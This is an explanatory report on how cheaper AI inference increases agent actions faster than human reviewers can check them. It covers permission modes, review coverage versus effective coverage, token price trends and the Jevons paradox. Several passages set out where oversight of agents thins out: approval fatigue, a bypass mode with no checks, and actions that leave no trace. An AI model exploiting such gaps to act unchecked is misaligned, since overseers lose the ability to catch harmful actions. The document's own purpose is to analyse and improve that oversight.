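# Cheap AI inference and the growing volume of unreviewed agent actions

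## Agent actions, review and coverage

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Organisations that deploy agents usually want a person to review at least some of these actions. The price of running a model keeps falling, while an hour of a reviewer's time costs about as much as before, so the number of actions can grow faster than the number that people check. Review coverage is the share of actions that a reviewer checks.

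### One session, counted

Anthropic gives a worked example in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent. A developer types one request, asking the agent to fix the failing tests in a source file called auth.ts. The software around the model sends it the request, and the model returns either text or a call to one of its tools. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model returns text alone.

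| Model call | Tool calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Three failures |
| 2 | Read auth.ts; read the test file | Contents of both files |
| 3 | Edit auth.ts; run the tests again | All three tests pass |
| 4 | None | Closing message: bug fixed, tests pass |

That makes four model calls and five tool calls. Each model call is an instance of inference, or running a trained model to produce output. Providers price inference by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each call includes the session's history, so the fourth processes the request, both files and both sets of test results again, although caching makes the repeated part cheaper.

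Each tool call is an action. The marginal cost of an action is the cost of taking one more, excluding fixed costs such as training the model. Anthropic's documentation shows a sample cost of $0.0312 for a whole run of a similar test-fixing agent.

Review coverage depends on whether we count tool calls or some larger unit. Programmers often bundle an agent's work into a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that someone can review before merging it. If the developer in the example reads every line of the pull request, coverage is 100% by pull request but 20% by tool call, because the pull request shows only the edit and not the two test runs and two file reads. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use agents, counts individual tool calls because the company cannot reliably link separate requests from outside customers into sessions.

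Real sessions are much longer than five actions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work in public. The logs contain about 229,000 prompts and 1,996,558 tool calls, or roughly 111 actions per session and 9 per prompt. More than 45% of the actions were shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system), while the tools for editing and writing files accounted for about 16%. Some shell commands also change files and so leave traces in the final code, but a command that copied data to another server might leave none. The sample leans towards early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool, so sessions in other workplaces may look different.

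### Where a person could look

How many of the five actions in the example would a person see before they happen? That depends on a setting. Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine when the software shows a permission prompt, a request for a person's approval before an action. In some modes an automated reviewer, a model or program that checks actions and can block them, takes the person's place. Applying the rules in Anthropic's documentation to the example, and assuming that the developer has saved no special rules and that all the files sit in the working folder, gives these counts:

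| Permission mode | Actions a person must approve | Actions an automated reviewer checks | Actions with no check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3 (both test runs, the edit) | 0 | 2 |
| Accept edits | 2 (both test runs) | 0 | 3 |
| Auto | 0 | 2 (both test runs) | 3 |
| Bypass permissions | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Even the strictest of these modes allows the two file reads without a prompt. The defaults have also changed since February 2026, when Anthropic described them as requiring users to approve each action by hand. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode.

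A single answer can also change the count. The prompt for the test command, as reproduced by Anthropic, lets the developer approve once, approve and stop being asked about that command, switch to auto mode, or refuse. A developer who picks the second option at the first test run will see no prompt at the second, and the saved rule carries over to later sessions in the same repository. One decision can therefore approve an unlimited number of future actions. A coverage figure means little until someone has decided whether those actions count as "reviewed".

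The word "reviewed" also leaves unclear how a person checked an action. They may have approved it beforehand, watched it live, read about it afterwards, or checked only the final result.

Approval beforehand is the only one of these that can reliably stop a harmful action before it starts, but it also interrupts the most. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. To address this, the company introduced a plan mode, in which the agent sets out its intended steps and the user edits or approves the whole plan before any source file changes. Because the user approves the overall strategy rather than each step, a separate check is still needed to confirm that the later actions match the plan.

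A person who watches live can stop the agent at any moment. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call. Live watching could in principle cover every action, but logs don't record whether anyone was looking at the screen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Work is also harder to follow when an agent hands tasks to subagents, which are other agents that work on part of the job, because it no longer runs in a single thread. This happened at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged.

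Reviewing actions afterwards is slower but can be much more thorough. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file, so a reviewer could go through all five actions the next morning. By then the actions have happened, and how much it helps to find a harmful one depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

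Finally, the developer may check only the result, which in the example means reading the closing message or noticing that the tests now pass. This takes the least effort and is often reasonable for a small bug with good tests. But the second test run was itself one of the agent's actions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly count any check a machine can measure, such as a passing unit test, as execution, and reserve "verification" for what the tests leave out. A change to auth.ts could pass three tests and still open a security hole that none of them covers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests, and that an agent would do what its plan described.

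### Coverage, depth and effective coverage

Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a period. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) adds the condition that this time must be enough for review at the depth the institution requires. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific peer review, where people submit documents, but the definition also applies to agents with little change. When the work exceeds the capacity, either some items receive no review or each item receives a shallower one.

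Only the first of these shows up as lower coverage. An organisation can hold coverage at 100% indefinitely by cutting the time per item. Naito points to evidence from patent examination, where every application has an examiner. Patent offices give examiners fewer hours per application after a promotion. The examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid.

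The measure that matters for safety is effective coverage, the share of harmful actions that review catches. It equals the share of harmful actions that are checked, multiplied by the chance that a check detects the harm. An example with invented figures shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 50 of them harmful, and one reviewer has 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes) to spend on them.

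| How the reviewer spends the time | Harmful actions checked | Chance of detection | Harmful actions caught | Coverage | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds on every action | 50 | 10% | 5 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 seconds on a random 100 | 5 | 80% | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 seconds on the 100 riskiest | 40 | 80% | 32 | 10% | 64% |

A reviewer who glances at every action can truthfully report full coverage but misses nine in ten harmful ones. Carefully checking a random tenth catches slightly fewer, although the sample can also be used to estimate how much harm is occurring. The large gain comes from checking the riskiest actions, but this requires a way to rank actions by risk with little effort, which the reviewer may not have in practice. In the example, 40 of the 50 harmful actions fall in the riskiest tenth. If the ranking were no better than chance, the last row would match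 the one above it.

The detection rates matter just as much. If reviewers had been able to spot half of the harmful actions in five seconds, glancing at every action would have caught 25 of them, far more than the random sample did. Some harms are visible at a glance, such as a command that deletes a whole folder, but others are not, such as a subtle flaw in login code. The right depth of review therefore depends on the kind of action.

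Organisations also cannot determine effective coverage from their own records. Naito distinguishes the errors reviewers detect from those they miss, and observes that institutions see and respond to only the detected ones. In the first row of the table, the log would contain 1,000 reviews and 5 problems. The agent would appear well supervised, with a harm rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

The same gap limits what the available statistics can establish. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of manual permission prompts. That rate could come from careful reviewers who see mostly harmless requests or from users who press "yes" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call the second pattern approval fatigue and warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many of the requests were harmful, either by planting harmful ones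 or by identifying them another way.

### Cheaper actions and the reviewer's hour

Catalini and colleagues' economic model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on a qualified person's wage, their experience, and how long the outcome takes to become clear. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, while the quality of an investment may take years to judge. Experienced people check faster but also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, each check becomes more expensive.

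The paper uses this to explain why the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, because a person could judge the output in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes can't be judged as quickly. The model is theoretical and does not measure either cost. It also treats human time as the hard limit on verification, though the paper calls for tools that would help people check more in an hour. Such tools could slow the divergence, but to prevent it they would have to raise a reviewer's output as fast as the number of actions needing review grows.

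Lower review coverage can be acceptable. Few people would want to approve every file read in a session of 111 actions, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions on its public interface appear to be irreversible. An organisation could leave most actions unchecked and lose little if it still checked the ones that can do damage. Even an organisation that approves every action could learn very little about what its agents do.

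Agents can take more actions for the same money, but reviewers have the same number of hours, so a growing share of actions will go unchecked unless the form of review changes. Organisations can use automated reviewers, check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, reserve human review for plans or irreversible steps, or limit the volume of actions to what their reviewers can handle.

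## What an agent action costs compared with a human check

People use "the cost of inference" for three prices. The price per token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. The price of a fixed level of performance is what a buyer pays to get a given result, such as a certain test score, from the cheapest model that can achieve it. The cost of a whole task is what a buyer spends to finish a job with whichever model they choose. A task can become more expensive while tokens get cheaper if the model uses enough of them, and the reverse can also happen.

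*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

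### The price per token

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traces token prices back to 2020, when OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025, the price had fallen 600-fold, to the $0.10 Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far more capable model.

Prices have fallen unevenly. Du fits a curve of steady percentage decline to each class of model and finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. The curve explains only 19% of the variation in the cheapest models' prices, so their halving time is a rough guide at best. Flagship prices don't follow such a curve, which explains only 3% of their variation. Du attributes this to the premium on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The premium averaged 31.5 times over four quarters, but in one quarter the typical reasoning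 model cost about half as much as other models because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap reasoning model.

Top prices rose and then eased during 2026. A comparison in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) implies that OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 in the spring. OpenAI's current price list, *Flagship models*, shows $50 for GPT-6 Astra and $40 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic made the same cut to its output price. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5.1 and cost $40 with the newer model, while the input price fell from $10 to $8. Both Fable versions are still cheaper than the older Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $15 and $75.

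According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon doubled to $4 for input and $20 for output on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended. The introductory prices of several of Google's cheaper Flash models will double on 1 January 2027.

Few buyers pay close to the list price of output for most of their tokens, because agents read far more than they write and providers heavily discount text they have already processed. Claude Haiku 4.5 lists at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, but businesses on the corporate spending platform Ramp paid an average of $0.40 per million tokens for it in April 2026.

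The average price that US businesses on Ramp's platform paid for AI fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, attributes the fall to price cuts by providers, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model, and to customers moving to cheaper models. The average therefore reflects both lower prices for the same product and a change in what people buy. Ramp's separate average for April was already $0.72, so either most of the fall came within weeks of the peak or the two figures aren't comparable.

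An index from the data company Silicon Data also shows prices falling. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* reports the index second-hand, giving a peak near $2.07 per million tokens in May and $0.97 on 31 August, a fall of 53% rather than the headline's 60%. The article attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses on its platform used open-source models, so that explanation doesn't fit Ramp's customers well.

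### The price of a fixed level of performance

Estimates of how quickly a given capability gets cheaper vary the most. Using data to early 2025, Epoch AI took a well-known model's score on each of six benchmarks, found successively cheaper models that matched or beat it, and fitted a trend to their prices. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, did better for $0.12.

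The upper end of that range is extrapolated from only seven months. Epoch AI's fitted price for matching a later model, GPT-4o, on the same questions fell from $11.09 to $0.21 between May and December 2024. This 53-fold drop becomes almost 900-fold only if the same pace continues for a full year. The analysis also compares prices per token, so it doesn't account for the extra tokens reasoning models use. Epoch AI now says the estimate "isn't ideal evidence" for this reason, and because exposure to some benchmarks' questions in training may have raised models' scores.

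Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for token use. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (rescaled score) + β₂ × time

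The cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics questions fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The rate was almost half that when the researchers included all the models. It also varied with difficulty. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

Besides counting tokens, Gundlach and colleagues used more models per benchmark than Epoch AI had, and their data start after some of the steepest early price falls. To estimate how much of the decline reflects better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for a mark-up, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms alone cut prices about threefold a year. The rest of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and from competition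 between providers, and competition can reduce margins only so far.

Of the benchmarks studied, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to agent work. It tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. The average rate of decline looked similar on this benchmark, but the estimate uses only 19 models, and its margin of error includes no decline at all. The estimates for science questions are not a substitute, because an agent has to stay on track over dozens of steps.

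Epoch AI's own later estimate, from February 2026, is also a fall of "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. The FrontierMath example is at the bottom of that range, since a threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year. Prices are falling because developers train small models to imitate the output of large ones, providers run the same model with less computation, newer models reason more concisely, and each generation of chips does more work per dollar. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, because below some size a model may be too small to make a capable agent. Small imitator models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in messier use, so price declines measured on benchmarks may overstate how quickly real capability is getting cheaper.

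### The cost of a whole task

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running each benchmark on the models of the day, whatever their score, stayed flat or rose over the same period. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars. People wanted better results, so they used larger models that reasoned for longer, which used up the savings.

Gartner (2026), the consultancy, says that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, although it doesn't explain in its press release how it arrived at the range. It forecasts that by 2030 a provider's cost of running a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) will have dropped by more than 90% from its 2025 level. That is about 37% a year, much slower than the benchmark estimates, partly because the forecast holds the size of the model fixed and so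 leaves out the gains from replacing large models with small ones. Gartner also expects that providers will keep some of the savings and that total spending on inference will rise.

Company budgets suggest that agents still cost a significant amount to run. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Uber used up its annual budget for two coding agents in four months and then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request. Among the top 1% of firms on Ramp, the median firm spent $7,205 on AI per employee in August 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough to pay a reviewer for five hours at $60 an hour.

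Chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI predicted that access to the best models would become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Prices since then have broadly matched that prediction. OpenAI's top output price has risen from $30 to $40, and the average price that Ramp's customers pay has fallen. But the new top models are also more capable, which may explain their higher prices as much as scarcity does.

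### One action against a 30-second check

A worked example puts these prices next to the cost of a person's time. When an action takes one model call, its cost is:

(new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Epoch AI treats 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens as typical for a coding agent request. In one of its estimates, it assumes that 80% of the input is cached, meaning the provider processed it in an earlier call and can reuse it. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the 5,000 new input tokens cost 4 cents at $8 per million, the 20,000 cached tokens cost 0.8 cents at $0.40 per million, and the output costs 4 cents at $40 per million. The total is 8.8 cents, compared with 24 cents without caching.

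If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds checking the action, the check costs 50 cents. The table compares this cost with that of one action on six models, using list prices from late 2026 and the same number of tokens for each.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | One action | Actions for the price of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 8.8 cents | 5.7 |
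| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 8.4 cents | 6.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 4.4 cents | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 2.2 cents | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | 1.2 cents | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna (half-price Flex rate) | $0.05 | $0.005 | $0.25 | 0.06 cents | 833 |

"Near zero" fairly describes the cost of an action by the smallest model in the table, but an action by the best models costs about a sixth as much as the human check. The gap between the top and bottom rows is somewhat misleading, because a weaker model may need more steps to do the same job or may fail to do it.

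The figures depend on the length of the session. Late in a long session, the input might reach 128,000 tokens. If 5,000 of those are new and the rest are cached, an action on GPT-6.2 Astra costs 13 cents. If the cache has expired, it costs $1.06, twice as much as the check. Human review can itself cause the cache to expire. Anthropic's cheaper caching option keeps text for five minutes, so if an agent waits longer than that for someone's approval, its history may have to be processed again at full price. Storing text in the cache also costs extra, about one cent more for the 5,000 new tokens in the example.

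But a single model call can contain several tool calls, which lowers the cost of each, as when the agent in the auth.ts example read two files at once. Small jobs are also cheap. In an example from Anthropic's price list, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 53 cents with caching, including a charge for running the session. An hour of that agent's work costs about as much as half a minute of the reviewer's.

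### When inference becomes ten times cheaper

If the price of tokens falls tenfold and the reviewer's wage and speed stay the same, the GPT-6.2 Astra example changes as follows:

| | Current prices | Inference ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 8.8 cents | 0.88 cents |
| One 30-second check | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Actions for the price of one check | 5.7 | 57 |
| One action plus its check | 58.8 cents | 50.9 cents |
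| Check's share of the combined cost | 85% | 98% |

A tenfold fall in the price of inference makes an unchecked action 90% cheaper but a checked one only 13% cheaper. Review was already most of the cost of a checked action, so further price cuts hardly affect what an organisation pays for checked work. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged averaged 111 actions. At 8.8 cents each, those actions would cost about $10, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take almost an hour and cost $55.50. After the tenfold fall, the actions would cost about $1 and the checks would still cost $55.50.

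How soon the cost of an agent action falls tenfold depends on which models an organisation buys and how fast their prices drop. An organisation that is content with today's level of performance, and switches its agents to cheaper models as those models reach that level, could see a tenfold fall in 12 to 17 months if the estimate that prices fall 5 to 10 times a year holds for agent work. At the rate Du found for the cheapest models, whose prices halved every 1.1 years, it would take more than three and a half years. An organisation that always buys the newest top model might not see the fall at all. Ramp's customers are somewhere in between. Frontier models accounted for 45% of their tokens in early September, down from a peak of 53% in August, and some companies now set a cheaper model as the default for their staff.

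The cost of an action depends as much on how many tokens it uses as on the price per token. If tokens become ten times cheaper but each action uses five times as many, an action costs 4.4 cents instead of 0.88, and one check costs as much as 11 actions instead of 57. The ratio of check cost to action cost still rises, but far more slowly. It would stop rising if token use grew as fast as prices fell, or if reviewers sped up at the same rate. A five-second glance costs 8.3 cents, slightly less than a GPT-6.2 Astra action today, but it would cost more than nine times as much as the action if token prices fell tenfold and token use stayed the same.

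This only requires agent actions to keep getting cheaper relative to human review, not inference to be free. An action costs 9 cents, so the price can keep falling for a long time before it nears zero.

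## How falling prices increase the number of actions

People use more of a thing when it becomes cheaper to use. If the cause is a gain in efficiency, economists call the extra use a rebound effect. The best-known example is coal, which the English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote about in 1865. James Watt's steam engine did the same work as earlier engines with less coal, but total coal consumption soared (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). Cheaper steam power made engines worth using for many more jobs. When a rebound outweighs the saving, as it did with coal, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

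If a new engine halves the coal needed for each job and the number of jobs rises by half, coal consumption falls by a quarter. If the number of jobs triples, consumption rises by half. Only the second case is a Jevons paradox, but the number of jobs increases in both. For AI agents, actions correspond to the jobs, and money or computing power corresponds to the coal. A person who reviews agents' work has more actions to review even if total spending or computing use falls.

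### The demand curve

A simple demand curve relates the number of actions to their price:

N = A × p^(−e)

N is the number of actions in a period and p is the price of one action. The price elasticity, e, is the percentage by which N rises for each 1% fall in price. A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how capable the models are and how many people use them. Total spending is N × p. If the price falls tenfold and A stays the same, the curve gives these results:

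| Elasticity | Number of actions | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 90% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Down 68% |
| 0.78 | 6 times as many | Down 40% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | Up 26% |

When the price falls, the number of actions rises at any elasticity above 0, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1, which is the condition for a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 0.5, there would be no Jevons paradox, but a team whose reviewers could barely keep up before the price fell would now have more than three times as many actions to check in the same hours.

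A company that spends a fixed amount on AI each month has an elasticity of 1. Uber limits AI spending to $1,500 per employee per month, but if prices fall tenfold, an employee at the limit can buy ten times as many actions.

Falling inference prices increase the number of actions much less when a person checks every action, because the buyer also pays for the check. In the earlier example, a tenfold fall in inference prices cut the combined cost of an action and its check from 58.8 to 50.9 cents. On the same demand curve, the number of checked actions would rise by only 7% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17% at 1.1. Cheaper inference therefore mostly adds actions that no one is paid to check.

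The curve also assumes the same elasticity at every price. Researchers have mostly measured elasticity from modest price differences, so applying their figures to a tenfold fall in price is an extrapolation.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its elasticity estimate uses only open-source models on OpenRouter, because several companies host the same open-source model at different prices. The researchers could therefore compare the tokens each host served per day with the price it charged, while holding the quality of the model fixed.

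The first estimate, based on 32,539 daily observations, was an elasticity of 0.55, adjusted for the date and for features such as speed. That figure is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts, is 1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be above or below 1.

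The elasticity for the whole market is probably well below 1.11. A host that cuts its price gains some new use, but it also takes customers from other hosts, which wouldn't happen if every host cut its price at once. OpenRouter's software also chooses a host automatically for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response may not involve a customer's decision. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against a Jevons paradox in the short run, though they don't estimate the market-wide elasticity.

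The paper also tracks how use changed when new models arrived. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. But Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use while taking little from other models. So did Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI that was free in one popular coding app. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, but they suggest that a cheap model can create new work for AI, while a better model at the same price often replaces its predecessor.

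*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University study, covers 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products by provider and tier, such as one company's flagship models, because the average prices of these groups did change. The estimated elasticity depends on the assumed size of the whole market, including demand that OpenRouter doesn't serve. It is 0.78 if the market is twice the use observed on OpenRouter, and 1.10 if it is 1.5 times that use.

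Nobody knows the true size of that market, so we can't tell from Lisk's data whether the elasticity is above 1. The figure also includes switching between products, as does the one from Demirer and colleagues. A group's average price can fall just because its customers move to a cheaper model in the same group.

A set of discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total discounts to 60% and 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched the same day as both, stayed at full price and serves as a comparison. The elasticities in the table are calculated from the discounts and the growth in tokens.

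| Model | Discount from 30 July | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | – |

Sol's use also jumped when it got its own 50% discount on 17 August, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The effect of a price cut is hard to isolate when a company makes the cut because a product isn't selling. OpenAI instead attributed its cut to making the models more efficient to run, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), although Axios also mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

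Switching between models inflates these elasticities. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and products that start so small can grow elevenfold without any increase in total use. About three-quarters of the gain in share came from other companies' models, and the rest from OpenAI's other models. The shares don't show how many of the tokens were new, because most rivals' volumes also rose during those weeks, only more slowly. The discounts show that buyers react strongly when one model becomes cheaper than its rivals, but not how much total use would rise if every model became cheaper.

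### Why growth in use is not an elasticity

When the OpenRouter discounts ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, though they stayed below their original level. Even so, average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. A likely explanation is that some customers had tried the models while they were cheap and then moved larger jobs to them. About 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used the models during the discount kept using them. In a post reproduced by traeai, OpenRouter attributed the higher volume mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers.

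Longer trends also don't isolate the effect of price. Rogelberg reports that, according to the consultancy Bain, the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the similar rise in spending "Jevons paradox in action". If price were the only cause, Bain's figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.5. But at the elasticity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, halving the price would have raised use to only 2.2 times its earlier level, and other causes would have had to multiply it by another 2.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, other causes would have had to multiply it by 3.9.

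Bain's analysts point to better models and longer tasks. Companies upgraded to newer models rather than saving money by keeping the old ones. Agents also used more tokens per request as they became able to do more complex work, and teams asked for more once they believed AI could handle larger jobs. New users also add to the total.

These causes affect reviewers in different ways:

| Cause of higher token use | Effect on the number of actions | Effect on review |
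|---|---|---|
| Lower price | Rises, because more jobs are worth running | Same reviewers, more actions |
| Better models | Usually rises, because people delegate more, though a good model may need fewer attempts | Same reviewers, possibly harder work to check |
| New users | Rises | Each new user may also review some of the work |
| Longer tasks | Rises, but often more slowly than tokens | More actions behind each request |

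Use can also grow with little or no change in price. In the 27 weeks that Lisk studied, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled while the prices of individual models barely changed. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *I/O 2026* that staff use of the company's internal developer tools grew from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. He describes a new model and a redesigned coding platform, and employees don't pay list prices. Some prices rose as use grew. Tunguz reports in *There’s not enough AI* that the output price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations.

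Average prices, like those from Ramp, also depend on which models customers choose. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in January 2026 with one in November. Paid token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell 83%, partly because customers chose cheaper models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes developers replacing expensive models with cheap open-source ones for easier tasks, and reports that the volume going to Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August.

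Dividing the logarithm of the growth in use by the logarithm of the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 2.1 for the whole period. If use really responded to price that strongly, a tenfold price fall would multiply the number of tokens by more than 100. EconoTimes reports that an "elasticity measure" for the same platform fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Buyers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much in half a year, so the measure probably also reflects new models and new customers.

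The response to price also depends on how long buyers have to adjust. A developer can send requests to a cheaper host within a day, but a company may need months to decide that an agent should check every invoice, and longer to reorganise the work around it. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price differences, so they say a Jevons paradox remains possible over longer periods and would fit the huge growth in use. None of these studies separates the effect of falling prices from that of better models, which a long-run estimate would have to do because the two usually arrive together.

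For planning review, the short-run estimates are best treated as a rough guide to the response soon after a price cut. The long-run response could well be larger. Even on the cautious reading, in which market-wide elasticity is well below 1, lower prices increase the number of actions.

### How fast token use has grown

Google publishes one of the longest records of token use. According to Pichai, its products processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026. Google's *Q3 earnings call* gives 980 trillion for July 2025 and 1,300 trillion for October. The investor Tunguz noticed then that growth had slowed, with the monthly total rising by 107 trillion tokens each month, down from about 250 trillion. Tunguz suggested that limits on free users, a shortage of data centre capacity and better caching might explain the slowdown. Growth then picked up, and the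 monthly total rose by an average of about 270 trillion tokens each month between October and May.

Outside developers connect their software to Google's models through an interface called the API. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that this traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. At that rate, the API handles about 1,400 trillion tokens a month, more than all of Google's products did in October 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that one model, Gemini 4 Neon, had processed 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after its launch.

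OpenRouter has grown faster still. Lisk counted about 10 trillion tokens a week on the platform in late February 2026, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion in the week to 22 November. But OpenRouter handles only a small share of global inference, roughly 1% according to its chief operating officer in June (SaaStr, *Agents just passed humans in token usage*), and its customers can switch models more easily than most. Its total also depends heavily on a few models. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December shows one cheap DeepSeek model accounting for 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, down 28% from the week before.

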